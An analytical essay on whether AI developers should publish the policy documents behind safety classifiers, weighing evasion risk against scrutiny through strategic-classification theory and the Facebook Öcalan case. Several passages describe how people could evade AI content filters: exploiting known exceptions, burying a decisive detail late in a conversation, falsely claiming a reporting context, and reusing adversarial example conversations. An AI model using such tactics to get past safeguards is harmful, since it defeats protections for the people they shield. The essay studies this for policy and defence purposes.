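# Publishing or withholding the policy documents behind AI safety classifiers

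## What a classifier policy document contains and what can be released

A safety classifier is a model that reads a prompt, a reply or a whole conversation and labels it as harmful or not. Chatbot companies run these classifiers alongside their chatbots to block harmful exchanges or send them to a human reviewer, and social media platforms use similar models on posts. The label depends on a policy document, the written rules for what counts as harmful in a category such as harassment or fraud. This document is sometimes called a constitution, a taxonomy or a specification. It may have a line or two per category, or run to hundreds of lines and include conversations written to mislead the classifier. Developers disagree about whether to publish the long ones.

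### How a policy document enters a classifier

In the most direct arrangement, a model reads the policy document afresh with every conversation. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the arrangement as a formula, in which the prompt *q* joins three texts:

*q* = concat(instruction *I*, policy *P*, content *C*)

The model returns a probability for each label the policy defines, and the operator flags the content when the probability of a violation passes a chosen threshold. To change the rules, the operator edits the policy and leaves the model unchanged. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* warns that the model may need more time and computing power than an ordinary classifier, and recommends screening content first with a filter that needs less of both.

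A policy document can also serve as the plan for a classifier's training data. Developers have a language model write harmful and harmless examples for each category in the document, then train the classifier on them. Anthropic built its classifiers this way, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report, the company Astroware AI describes writing 46 policy documents, 29 on kinds of harm and 17 on ordinary harmless requests. The documents contain 2,940 subcategories in total, from which the company generated about 1.26 million prompts. The entry for arson lists words that occur in both criminal and legitimate requests, such as "accelerant", followed by the legitimate uses that a classifier would most easily mistake for arson, such as fire investigation. The generator pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one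 that uses much the same vocabulary, so that the classifier cannot rely on keywords. The trained classifier runs without the document.

The remaining users are human labellers, whose decisions often become golden labels, the labels that developers treat as correct when they train or test a classifier. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), two team members independently labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky under Bluesky's own categories, and a third settled the disagreements. Some organisations combine these uses. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), Berlin and Swanda of Cisco AI Defense, the networking company's AI security business, gave the same documents to human annotators and language models. They propose using the models' answers as golden labels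 for training other classifiers.

How a policy document is used affects who has to see it. A company that trains a classifier can share the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and keep the document private. A customer that runs a policy-reading model on its own machines needs the document, and a company that employs labellers has to show them the rules.

### Why the documents grow long

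OpenAI's published definition of harassment, which Berlin and Swanda reprint, has two sentences. One covers content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target", and the other adds harassment that includes violence or serious harm. Cisco's policy document for the same category is over 300 lines long.

The difference is mostly in cases the two sentences leave open. It isn't clear from them whether harsh criticism of a politician's record, an insult aimed at a chatbot, or a threat quoted in a news report counts as harassment. Each of these needs a boundary ruling, a written decision on whether a specific kind of borderline case counts as harmful. Without one, every labeller and every model applies its own version of the category.

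At Cisco, such rulings were already scattered across a public description, a workbook that the human reviewers maintained, and a prompt inside the software. These contradicted one another on questions such as criticism of a public figure's professional performance, and the team had to settle each contradiction when merging them. More rulings came from cross-model disagreement, which is the number of conversations per 1,000 that two models label differently when they read the same policy. When two models disagree, software traces the disagreement to a section of the document and drafts an amendment, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. Every case the team investigates this way adds a permanent ruling to the document.

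Label descriptions also make up a small part of social media policies. Majumdar and colleagues counted 242 words of label descriptions in Bluesky's 3,014-word policy and 1,854 in Meta's 26,298-word policy.

Much of the extra text describes what a classifier should not flag. This matters because the base rate, the share of conversations or posts that fall in a harm category, is usually low. In a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, human labellers judged 27 (2.7 percent) unsafe. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of the other 973 would produce 29 false alarms, more than the number of unsafe posts. When the team added detailed enforcement rules to the bare label descriptions, the models flagged roughly half as many posts, and their F1 score, which balances missed harm against false alarms, rose by up to 25 percent.

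But more detail does not help every model or annotator. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-safeguard can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens (word fragments), but that policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or a few hundred words, worked best in early testing. Berlin and Swanda gave the smaller version of that model their full documents, and on most measures it agreed with the leading commercial models about as closely as those agreed with one another. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small commercial model, did worse and tended to match a harmful keyword and skip the exclusion that followed. Human annotators also missed written rules. Three out of four did not flag a request to download a copyrighted film for free, although their document lists piracy as a covered crime.

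### An invented example: counterfeit tickets

A mild category, the resale of counterfeit event tickets, is enough to show the parts of such a document. The short definition might read:

> This category covers content that offers forged or duplicated event tickets for sale, or that helps someone make or sell them. It includes selling one genuine ticket to several buyers.

That would do for a list of categories, but a labeller would soon meet a conversation about a genuine ticket at five times its face value, or one with a buyer who has been cheated and wants the money back. The document then acquires boundary rulings:

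> Selling a genuine ticket above face value does not count, even where local law forbids it. Neither does asking how to recognise a forged ticket. Asking for help to resell a ticket the user knows is forged does count, even if the user bought it in good faith.

A worked example applies the rules to a whole conversation. A user says a friend is ill and asks for a friendly advertisement for the friend's concert ticket. The chatbot writes one. The user then asks for three more versions for other websites, and mentions in passing that all four buyers will receive the same barcode. The conversation is labelled "harmful", with the stated reason that the user intends to sell one ticket four times. Without the remark about the barcode, the label would be "harmless", since people often advertise a single item in several places.

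This conversation is also an adversarial example, written to mislead a classifier or to draw a harmful answer from a model. The decisive fact comes late, in an aside, after an innocent opening. Developers include such cases because real users try the same thing. A forger would learn very little from the ticket policy, but in a category such as weapons, the same kinds of entry would describe more dangerous conduct.

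### The parts and the degrees of release

A developer can release most parts of a policy document, and of the classifier built from it, without releasing the others. The table includes the format description, which is a list of a policy document's parts and what each does, without the document's text.

| Part | In the ticket category | A published case |
|---|---|---|
| Category names | "Resale of counterfeit tickets" | HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, whose categories have names but no boundary criteria, according to Berlin and Swanda |
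| Short definitions | The two-sentence definition | Cisco's paragraph definitions, in Berlin and Swanda |
| Boundary rulings | The decision on tickets above face value | The allowed and forbidden cases in the spam policy that OpenAI prints |
| Example conversations | The advertisement with the shared barcode, its label and the reason | Short sample messages in the same spam policy |
| Test sets | Several hundred labelled conversations about tickets | The 4,000 Bluesky posts of Majumdar and colleagues |
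| Classifier weights | A trained model that flags ticket fraud | The two models of *HaloGuard 1.0* |
| Format description | A list of the sections and their purposes | The ten-part structure in Berlin and Swanda |

These parts overlap, so releasing one can reveal much of another. A labelled test set contains the results of the boundary rulings, and a reader can infer many of the rulings from it. Majumdar and colleagues gave models a selection of earlier moderation decisions in place of the written rules. On the random posts, the best model reached an F1 score of 0.59, against 0.60 with the rules. Only 27 posts in that sample were harmful, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that publishing a large labelled test set also reveals a fair part of the policy. Releasing the weights reveals some of it too, because anyone who has them can submit variations of a conversation and see where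 the label changes.

A developer can publish the whole policy document, a redacted version, or only a description of its format, as Cisco did. In the ticket case, a redacted version might keep the definition and the rulings but leave out the conversation about the barcode. Under controlled access, the developer gives the material only to applicants whose identity and purpose it has checked and who accept conditions. Because this option only limits who can read the material, a developer can combine it with any of the others, for example by publishing the format for everyone and giving the full document to a few approved laboratories. The developer can also release nothing. Bluesky keeps the rules for its human moderators private, so Majumdar and colleagues had to use the rules of Hive, the outside service that assigns some of Bluesky's labels automatically.

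### Two kinds of reproduction

How useful a release is to other researchers depends on what they want to reproduce. In a result reproduction, an independent team uses the original materials and obtains the reported numbers. For the ticket classifier, the team would need the policy document, the test conversations, and the same models with the same settings. In a method reproduction, an independent team follows the described procedure with its own materials and finds that it works. For the ticket classifier, the team would write its own ticket policy, collect its own conversations, and check whether models that read the long document disagree less often than models that read the two-sentence definition. A good format description might be enough for a method reproduction, but a result reproduction needs the original rulings, which a format description leaves out.

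The distinction is old, but the vocabulary is unsettled. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, which corresponds to result reproduction. It defines replicability as consistent results across studies that address the same question with their own data, which is closest to method reproduction. Other fields have used the two words the other way round. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, did so on the badges it awards to papers. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that it swapped the definitions to match usage elsewhere.

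The terms that Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis proposed in 2016 to end the confusion can also mislead readers. According to Plesser's *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (2018), their "methods reproducibility" requires enough detail about procedures and data for others to repeat the same procedures exactly, while their "results reproducibility" requires an independent study to reach the same results. "Result reproduction" therefore means roughly what they call methods reproducibility, and "method reproduction" is closer to their results reproducibility.

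### The dispute over publication

Developers who withhold a detailed policy document regard it as dual-use, meaning useful both for protection and for causing harm. They see its release as an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, because the rulings and adversarial examples that make labels consistent could also help someone get past the classifier. The argument for publication is that outsiders cannot judge whether a label is right without reading the rule behind it, or confirm a published number without the materials that produced it. The National Academies make the general point that others need data and code to confirm a result, though they ask journals to ensure access only as far as ethics and law allow. The disagreement is partly about how to weigh security against scrutiny and partly about facts, in particular how much a published ruling adds to what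 an attacker can already learn by trial and error, and how much of the original work an independent team can rebuild from a format description.

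## How a published policy document could be misused

Berlin and Swanda say in one sentence that they withheld Cisco's policy documents because the documents contain "detailed descriptions of harmful behaviors and adversarial example conversations that could be misused". Berlin and Swanda don't say how, but there are at least four possibilities. A reader could use the exceptions to get past the filter, learn from the list of hazards which details matter, or reuse the example conversations. The examples could also end up in training data and spoil later tests.

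Nick Bostrom's paper *Information Hazards* (2011) classifies these risks partly by the form in which information spreads. Specific facts, such as the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus, are a data hazard. A general idea can be an idea hazard even without details. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many known facts are important, and a template hazard arises when someone supplies a model that others can imitate.

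### Evading the filter by knowing its exceptions

Someone trying to evade the classifier would mainly use the document's exclusions and boundary rulings. In the ticket category, a forger who read that selling a genuine ticket above face value does not count as a violation would know to describe the ticket as genuine. This takes no technical skill, only a plausible message and a story that stays consistent through the conversation. The individual rulings are a data hazard in Bostrom's terms, but most people would guess on their own that filters make exceptions for journalism or fiction.

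Cisco has already published part of this information. Berlin and Swanda name several exclusions, including fiction without a real target, hostility towards an AI, and security questions that are useful for both attack and defence. They also outline the harassment rules, under which the classifier should flag a conversation only if it has a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour. The withheld text would add the exact inclusions and exclusions under each of these elements, along with the worked cases, so the risk of publishing it depends on how much those additions would help someone evade the classifier.

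The gain from knowing a policy's exclusions also depends on how faithfully the classifier applies them. GPT-5.4 Nano, which tended to skip exclusions, flagged too much in 93 percent of its disagreements with Opus 4.6, a larger model from Anthropic. Knowing the exclusions would help little against such a model, but it would help more against one that follows the document closely, which is the kind of model the long documents are written for.

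### Learning which details matter

A policy for a dangerous technical field has to separate ordinary teaching from practical help, which requires writing down which details make the difference. Even if all of those details are in textbooks, a reader can learn from the policy which ones worry specialists. This is an attention hazard, and if the document includes the technical details themselves, it is also a data hazard. The risk comes from the lists of behaviours and the rulings on what counts as too specific. To exploit them, a reader needs both enough training to understand the hint and the means to act on it.

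Publishing a policy on harassment or hate speech carries little risk of misuse, because people already know how to insult each other. The risk is greater for Anthropic's classifiers, whose policy covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cisco's documents fall in between. They cover harassment and ordinary crime, but also attacks on AI systems, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. A detailed list of jailbreak techniques would give readers more usable instructions than a list of insults would.

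### Reusing the example conversations

An attacker could use the worked examples as templates. Each example in Cisco's documents consists of a conversation, its labels and the reasoning behind them. The software Berlin and Swanda use to maintain the documents has protections against prompt injection, in which a model treats text it is reading as instructions. They explain that the protections are there because the files contain adversarial examples.

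Copying an example takes no skill, but the company that wrote it has probably tested its own classifier on it, so a copy is more likely to work on another company's system. Producing new variants requires a language model that will write them and a way to tell which ones succeed. The stated reasoning makes this easier, since a forger who read the explanation in the ticket example would know to leave out the remark about the barcode.

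People can also use policy documents to generate prompts in bulk. *HaloGuard 1.0* used them to generate about a million training prompts. That total doesn't measure how many of the prompts would get past a classifier, but a person with the same documents and a similar generator could produce prompts for that purpose.

### Contaminating tests

The fourth problem can arise by accident. AI companies collect training text from the web, and that text may include a published policy document. A later model could then have seen the document's example conversations with their correct labels. If researchers test the model on those conversations, or on close variants, a high score may reflect memory rather than judgement. A vendor could also train on them deliberately to make its product look better.

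Contamination can affect the examples, the edge-case rulings and any test set made from them. Cisco, for example, generates its test suites from its policy documents. Contamination does not fit Bostrom's categories well, because it can happen without anyone reading the information and acting on it. It is the easiest of the four problems to limit, since a developer can keep a separate test set hidden.

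### A formal model of evasion

Computer scientists study the first kind of misuse under the name strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe it as a game between two players. The first player, called Jury, publishes a classifier *f* that returns +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The second, called Contestant, knows *f* and starts with features *x*. Contestant may change them to *x′* at a cost *c(x, x′)*, and chooses the *x′* that maximises

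*f(x′) − c(x, x′)*

Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so Contestant changes *x* only when the change costs less than 2. Jury wants the decision to match the true label of the original *x*. The paper's example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success. Parents who know the rule can fill the attic with unread books to improve their child's chances.

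Let *x* be the harm score, between 0 and 1, that a content filter gives a message. The filter flags scores of 0.7 or more, and a message is accepted if it gets through. Suppose that lowering the score means a loss to the writer of 20 per unit, and that no writer would consider lowering it by more than 0.1, a loss of 2. The loss includes effort and reduced usefulness, since a message that no longer offers forged tickets is of no use to a forger.

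A writer whose message scores 0.79 can reword it to score just under the 0.7 threshold. This takes slightly more than 1.8 units of effort, which is worthwhile because getting the message through is worth 2. At a score of 0.8, rewording would take more than 2 units, so the writer leaves the message alone. A writer who knows the threshold can therefore get through any message that originally scored below 0.8. Without that knowledge, the writer can't tell whether to reword the message or by how much.

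The operator can respond by lowering the threshold to 0.6. The sender of a message that scores 0.7 would then have to lower its score by more than 0.1, which is no longer worthwhile, so the filter again stops everything it stopped before anyone learned the rule. But people sending harmless messages that score between 0.6 and 0.7, which used to pass, now have to change them too.

In an invented example of 10,000 messages, every message scoring 0.7 or more is harmful and the rest are harmless. Thirty of the harmful messages score between 0.7 and 0.8, and 200 of the harmless ones score between 0.6 and 0.7.

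| Threshold | Who knows it and rewords | Harmful messages let through | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Everyone who would benefit | 30 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Everyone who would benefit | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Only writers of harmful messages | 0 | 200 |
| 0.6 | Nobody | 0 | 200 |

The apparently perfect result in the third row depends on 200 innocent people rewording their messages. If their scores are evenly spread, the burden of rewording averages about 1 per person, half the value of getting a message through.

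Hardt and colleagues prove that a shifted threshold of this kind is the best response for a class of costs they call separable, where

*c(x, x′) = max(0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x))*

The cost is the value attached to the new position minus the value attached to the old one, or zero if that difference is negative. For costs of this form, an efficient algorithm can learn a nearly optimal threshold from labelled examples. Finding a nearly optimal classifier for costs in general is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists.

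They also tried the approach on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assigned each of 15 features a score for how much a spammer would lose by changing it. Removing a link scored high, because a spammer loses revenue without it, while changing the length of the text scored low. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when the spammers adapted only slightly, and even when the assumed scores were wrong. However, the spammers' responses were simulated, so the experiment does not show how real spammers would react to a published rule.

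### Whether hiding the rules helps

Hardt and colleagues hoped that a public classifier could sometimes perform as well as a secret one, though they accepted that some uses might need secrecy. They also considered secrecy unreliable, because rules leak and outsiders can partly infer them from a classifier's responses. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, examine what happens when people act on such incomplete knowledge. They define the price of opacity as

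*err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)*

Here *f̂* is the users' estimate of the classifier, based on decisions they have seen. The first term is the error rate when users respond to their estimate, and the second is the error rate when they respond to the real rule. If the difference is positive, the operator would make fewer mistakes by publishing.

In the filter example, the price of opacity depends on the threshold. At 0.6, secrecy keeps the 200 innocent writers from adjusting their messages to avoid being flagged, so the price is 200 in 10,000, or 2 percentage points. At 0.7, secrecy stops 30 harmful messages that publication would let through, so the price is minus 0.3 points. Ghalme and colleagues focus on the first case, in which a firm has already adjusted its classifier to withstand informed users and also keeps it secret.

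Their main theorem gives a condition under which secrecy must do harm. Let *E* be the people who get a different decision depending on whether they know the real rule. All of them would be accepted if they knew it and rejected if they relied on their estimate. The price of opacity is positive whenever

*P(E) > 2 err(f\*, f\*) + 2ε₁*

where *f\** is the best classifier available against informed users and *ε₁* is the additional error of the one the firm actually uses. The reasoning is short. Some people in *E* deserve rejection, and a public classifier would wrongly accept them, but there cannot be more of them than the public classifier has errors in total. If *E* is more than twice that size, most of its members are qualified people whom secrecy causes the firm to reject.

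The team tested this on 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper, with simulated applicants who could adjust six features, such as their use of credit cards. When applicants had seen only a few earlier decisions, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points, and roughly half of the creditworthy applicants who would have passed under a public rule were rejected. When each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions, secrecy still raised the error rate by about 4 points. In one of the team's artificial datasets, however, secrecy consistently lowered the error rate.

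An operator can also disclose part of the rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models this with people who share a set of beliefs about which classifier is in use. The operator truthfully announces a group of classifiers that includes the real one, and people then choose the change to their own features with the best expected result. The paper compares this to a technology firm that tells candidates to expect interview questions about lists and binary trees without revealing the questions.

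In one example, a firm screens applicants, two thirds of whom are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and an unqualified applicant can imitate a qualified one at a cost of 0.75. If the firm publishes its rule, the unqualified applicants imitate, everyone passes, and the firm is right about two thirds of them. The firm could instead name two possible rules, one accepting applicants who appear qualified and the other accepting those who appear unqualified. If applicants think the two rules equally likely, imitation does not improve their odds, so nobody imitates and the firm makes no mistakes. Saying nothing can work equally well here, so the example is better evidence against full disclosure than for partial disclosure. The more general argument for partial disclosure is that some information can help qualified people pass without giving unqualified people enough to do the same.

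*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion under a different assumption. It assumes that users are cautious and make a change only if it would satisfy every rule the operator might be using. In the filter example, the operator could keep the threshold at 0.7 and announce only that it lies between 0.6 and 0.7. A cautious writer whose harmful message scores 0.75 would have to get it below 0.6, which would take too much effort to be worthwhile. Harmless messages scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 would pass without changes, but cautious writers would change them unnecessarily.

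Hikri and Rosenfeld find that partial disclosure is generally best. They also prove that adding possible rules to an announced set can never reduce the effort legitimate users need to be certain of passing. But an operator allowed more ambiguity might choose a different classifier, and users' total effort could then fall.

Policies also change. Cisco's harassment document went from version 1.0 to version 1.5, and people may keep acting on what they know of an older version. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models users who cannot see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. Hiding the current classifier raises the guaranteed limit on the number of mistakes, in some cases by a factor of 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* sets the weighting. This limit describes the worst case, so a particular hidden filter may still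 do better than a public one.

### Where language classifiers break the assumptions

Someone who reads the ticket policy learns what the operator wants to flag, but not the classifier *f* in these models, so they don't know the threshold or what score a message will receive. The gap between knowing the policy and knowing the classifier is smallest when the classifier is an open-weight model that reads the policy directly, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, because a reader could run nearly the whole system themselves. If the classifier is a private model trained on examples, the document reveals the intended boundary, but the actual boundary may differ.

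The costs are also harder to describe. Adding a sentence of false context might take almost no effort and change a message's score considerably, while another message might be impossible to disguise without removing what made it useful, so no fixed allowance like 0.1 covers both. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) raises a different objection to separable costs: they make it free to move in at least one direction between any two positions. This is unrealistic for text, where rewording usually takes some effort in either direction.

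The most important assumption for publication is that qualified people study the rules and adapt. A loan applicant has a good reason to do so, but someone with an innocent question about forged tickets will not read 300 lines of policy before asking it. The most likely readers are people whose requests are often refused, including some journalists and security researchers as well as people with harmful aims. The fourth row of the table is therefore more realistic than the third, and the benefit that Ghalme and colleagues find in publication would be smaller for a chatbot than for a lender.

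Other differences between these models and chatbots make secrecy less effective. In the models, a person usually makes one change and gets one decision, whereas a chatbot user can try again after a refusal or spread a request over several messages. Hikri and Rosenfeld's cautious users give up when they cannot be sure of success, but a person who loses nothing by failing has no reason to be cautious. Vague rules deter such a person only if failed attempts have consequences, such as a suspended account.

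Most of the models also weight every error equally. That may be acceptable for ticket fraud, but one successful request for help with a weapon could do more damage than thousands of false alarms. Cohen and colleagues do consider operators that care about only one kind of error. For the most dangerous categories, an operator might accept a filter that is less accurate overall if it let fewer harmful requests through.

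The theory therefore gives good reason to doubt that hiding a rule always makes a classifier more accurate, but it cannot show how much a policy document would help someone evade a language classifier. Researchers could measure this by giving two groups of testers the same classifier and the same amount of time, showing the policy to only one group, and comparing how often each got harmful content through. None of the studies discussed here included such an experiment. Berlin and Swanda measured how well labellers agree, and the experiments on loans and spam simulated people's responses with a formula. Cisco's concern about evasion is plausible, but its paper contains no measurement to support it.

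### When disclosure helps attackers more than defenders

Without that measurement, the risk has to be judged case by case. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what to consider. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it during a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI had released in stages for fear of misuse. Their framework covers only security, not other benefits of publication such as scientific progress and accountability.

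To judge how much publication would help attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another. They call this counterfactual possession. They also ask whether attackers could understand and apply what they read, and how much they would need besides the information. Publication makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the information but not to discover it.

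How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already had the knowledge, how many more people would work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it can reach everyone affected. Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and distribute it automatically. Publishing a flaw in locks helps much less, because locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was for each building to stop using master keys.

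Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that attackers can use knowledge about defence, such as the design of a detection system. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, filtered its output through a detector and found that the remaining articles were harder to detect. The detector recovered only after training on many of the new articles. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

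Some weaknesses in a policy document can be corrected like a software flaw, but others are like the master key to a set of locks, which makes the locks less secure but is also why people bought them. If the classifier reads its policy afresh each time, the operator can correct a badly worded ruling centrally and within minutes. A classifier trained from the document takes longer to correct because it needs new training data. The weakness created by an exclusion for news reporting has no good fix, because without the exclusion the classifier would flag reporters' legitimate work.

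The balance also depends on which part of the document is published and who reads it. Most people could guess that a filter makes an exception for fiction, so publishing that exception reveals little. They would be less likely to guess a ruling on an unusual combination of facts. For technical hazards, the most concerning readers are people with some training who do not know which detail to pursue. Outside experts could also find mistakes in the rulings, though this helps only if the developer acts on their reports.

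Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument that researchers may as well publish because someone else will soon release the same thing. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. A single harassment policy may add little to what is already public, but if every major developer published detailed policies, a reader could compare where each draws the line.

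### Is a list of exceptions a design or a key?

Security engineers have long objected to relying on secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. By this principle, a filter that fails once people know its rules was badly designed. But the principle allows the key to be secret, so it favours publishing a list of exceptions only if the list is part of the design and doesn't work as the key.

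Shevlane and Dafoe cite a similar distinction drawn by the legal scholar Peter Swire. Publishing software code tends to help defenders, because flaws in it are hard to keep secret and outside programmers help fix them. By contrast, an army keeps the location of its land mines secret because it has little to learn from outsiders.

A list of exceptions is in most respects more like a security system's design than its secret key. People can guess many of the exceptions, which they couldn't do with a good, random key. An operator also can't replace an exception for news reporting, as it could a key, without changing what the system allows. The list is hard to keep secret because labellers and some customers need it, and outsiders can improve it, for instance by pointing out a legitimate use that it omits.

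Publishing a policy can reveal some exceptions that people can exploit by lying about who they are. If text is labelled differently when its writer claims to be a journalist, anyone who knows this can make the same claim. The classifier has only the text, so it cannot verify the claim. Exceptions that depend on the material itself are safer to reveal. A forger gains nothing from learning that the policy allows advice on recognising forged tickets, because such advice does not help to make or sell them.

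Cisco's policy documents give every conversation two labels, one for whether the user is trying to cause harm and one for whether harmful material appears. A user who lies about their purpose might change the intent label without changing the content label. The two labels are not fully separate, because the harassment policy treats quoted threats as harmless content when the context is reporting or moderation, and a user could invent that context.

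The numerical threshold and any list of conversations that the classifier still gets wrong are closer to a cryptographic key. Both would directly help someone evade the classifier, and the operator can change them without changing the policy. Outsiders can also judge whether the rules are sensible without seeing either. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore supports publishing most exceptions while keeping the threshold and the list private. It offers less support for publishing exceptions that depend on a claim the operator cannot verify, at least until the operator can check the claim or has a second safeguard that does not rely on it.

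## What outsiders lose when the document stays private

Withholding a policy document also has drawbacks, mostly for people outside the company. A buyer can't tell why two classifiers score differently on the same test. A user whose post is removed can't point to the exception that should have protected it, and outsiders can't object to rules they haven't seen. Most of the evidence comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was itself called Facebook until October 2021. An outside board reviews some of Meta's decisions, and journalists have obtained the company's internal rules more than once. Many of those rules guide human moderators or chatbot developers, not classifiers, but they contain the same kinds of examples and rulings on borderline cases.

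### Comparing scores without knowing the boundary

HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, sorts them into seven named categories. Berlin and Swanda found no criteria for these categories in HarmBench's paper or software repository, so a reader has to infer the scope of each one from the requests in it. The categories also fit poorly with the lists companies use. HarmBench spreads what most companies call non-violent crime across separate labels for illegal acts, computer intrusion, chemical and biological harm, and copyright.

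HarmBench may never have had detailed written criteria, in which case there is no document to withhold. The effect on someone interpreting a score is the same. Suppose a test contains 100 conversations about tickets that its makers labelled harmful, and 20 of them offer genuine tickets above face value. A classifier that follows the ticket policy described earlier, under which such sales don't count as harmful, flags only the other 80. A rival whose policy forbids all resale at a profit flags all 100. The rival appears to be 20 percentage points better at detecting harm, although each classifier has applied its own policy perfectly. A buyer who could read the rulings behind the labels would see that the two companies disagree about ticket resale, and could choose the rule they prefer.

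The gap can be much wider in practice. Berlin and Swanda found pairs of definitions of non-violent crime that led to different labels for more than half of the HarmBench conversations.

The problem also affects companies that use testing software containing HarmBench prompts. Promptfoo and Garak are open-source tools that send harmful prompts to an AI system to find out which ones get through. According to Berlin and Swanda, Promptfoo offers HarmBench as a plugin covering all seven categories. Garak includes a copy of HarmBench's standard prompts for a test that works up to a harmful request over several messages, and another of its tests uses prompts derived from HarmBench. A company that runs either tool on its own product therefore adopts HarmBench's definition of harm, whether or not it matches the company's policy.

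The category boundaries hardly matter if the tool only counts how many prompts received a harmful answer, because every product faces the same prompts. They matter when the tool gives a separate score for each category, or when someone uses the category names as golden labels for a classifier. Berlin and Swanda give no example of a product comparison that came out wrong because of the boundaries, and they have an interest in the argument, since Cisco sells classifiers built on longer definitions.

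Some benchmarks publish more. SORRY-Bench, another collection of harmful requests, describes each of its categories in several sentences with examples. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has working definitions for 12 kinds of hazard. A reader can use these to see roughly what a score covers, though they don't settle every borderline case.

Because Cisco withholds its documents, its own results are also hard to interpret. Berlin and Swanda report that a series of amendments to the harassment document raised the F1 score from 0.47 to 0.65. F1 depends on a set of reference labels, so without seeing the amendments, a reader can't tell whether they helped models recognise harassment or moved the definition closer to the choices of whoever wrote the labels. Either would raise the score, but only better recognition would interest a customer who defines harassment differently.

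### An exception that Facebook lost

In April 2018 Facebook published the guidelines its moderators used to enforce its Community Standards, the rules on what people may post. It kept some of the more detailed guidance internal, including a 2017 ruling about its policy on dangerous individuals and organisations. The policy forbade users to express support for anyone Facebook had designated as dangerous, and the ruling made clear that discussing such a person's prison conditions did not count as support. Facebook wrote the ruling partly in response to international concern about Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), whom Turkey has held on the island of Imrali since 1999.

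Facebook later failed to carry the ruling over when it moved to a new review system around 2018. A copy remained in an annex to the training materials, where moderators were unlikely to find it. For about three years they enforced the prohibition without the exception.

A single appeal exposed the mistake, as the Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation* (2021) describes. Facebook created the Board to review its moderation decisions. In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Öcalan and invited people to discuss his solitary confinement. Facebook's software flagged the post, a moderator removed it, and a second moderator upheld the removal. The user then appealed to the Board. Facebook found the 2017 ruling, which plainly allowed the post, only when it was preparing its explanation for the Board. It restored the post in April, but by the end of June it had still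 not given the ruling back to its moderators.

The Board asked how many other posts moderators had wrongly removed, and Facebook said it had no technical way to find out. It did not track error rates for individual rules within the policy, or for exceptions that existed only in internal guidance. It had separate error rates for moderators and for automated decisions, but refused to share them.

The Board concluded that secrecy had helped the mistake go uncorrected. Facebook by default removed anything that looked like support while "keeping key exceptions hidden from the public", so users had no way of knowing that moderators were breaking the company's own rules. The Board understood Facebook's concern that some people would exploit fully published rules, but found it unacceptable to leave out the main exceptions.

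The case supports the Board's argument only in part. Facebook misplaced the ruling through poor record-keeping, and an internal audit could have found it. The user whose appeal exposed the mistake did not cite the exception, and the Board thought the post did not express support even under the public rule. However, if the exception had been public, any user could have cited it in an appeal from 2018 onwards, which would have given Facebook many opportunities to notice the mistake.

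Cisco's software makes this accident less likely because it regenerates the classification prompts, labelling guidelines and test suites from a single document whenever that document changes. An exception should therefore not disappear from one and survive in another. But if someone deleted an exception from the document itself, the prompts, guidelines and tests would all lose it. Several models given the same incomplete document might then agree on the wrong label, and Cisco would miss the error because it finds gaps mainly by looking for disagreement between models. An outsider who knew that the exception used to be there could point it out.

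A lost ruling can also affect classifiers. Facebook's moderators record their decisions by answering a series of guiding questions, and the answers help train the software that detects violations. The Board recommended that Facebook check its training data for wrong decisions that resulted from the missing exception. Facebook (2021) declined because the exception had been in the moderators' supplementary guidance, not in the guiding questions. It concluded that neither the ruling nor its absence had affected the automated systems.

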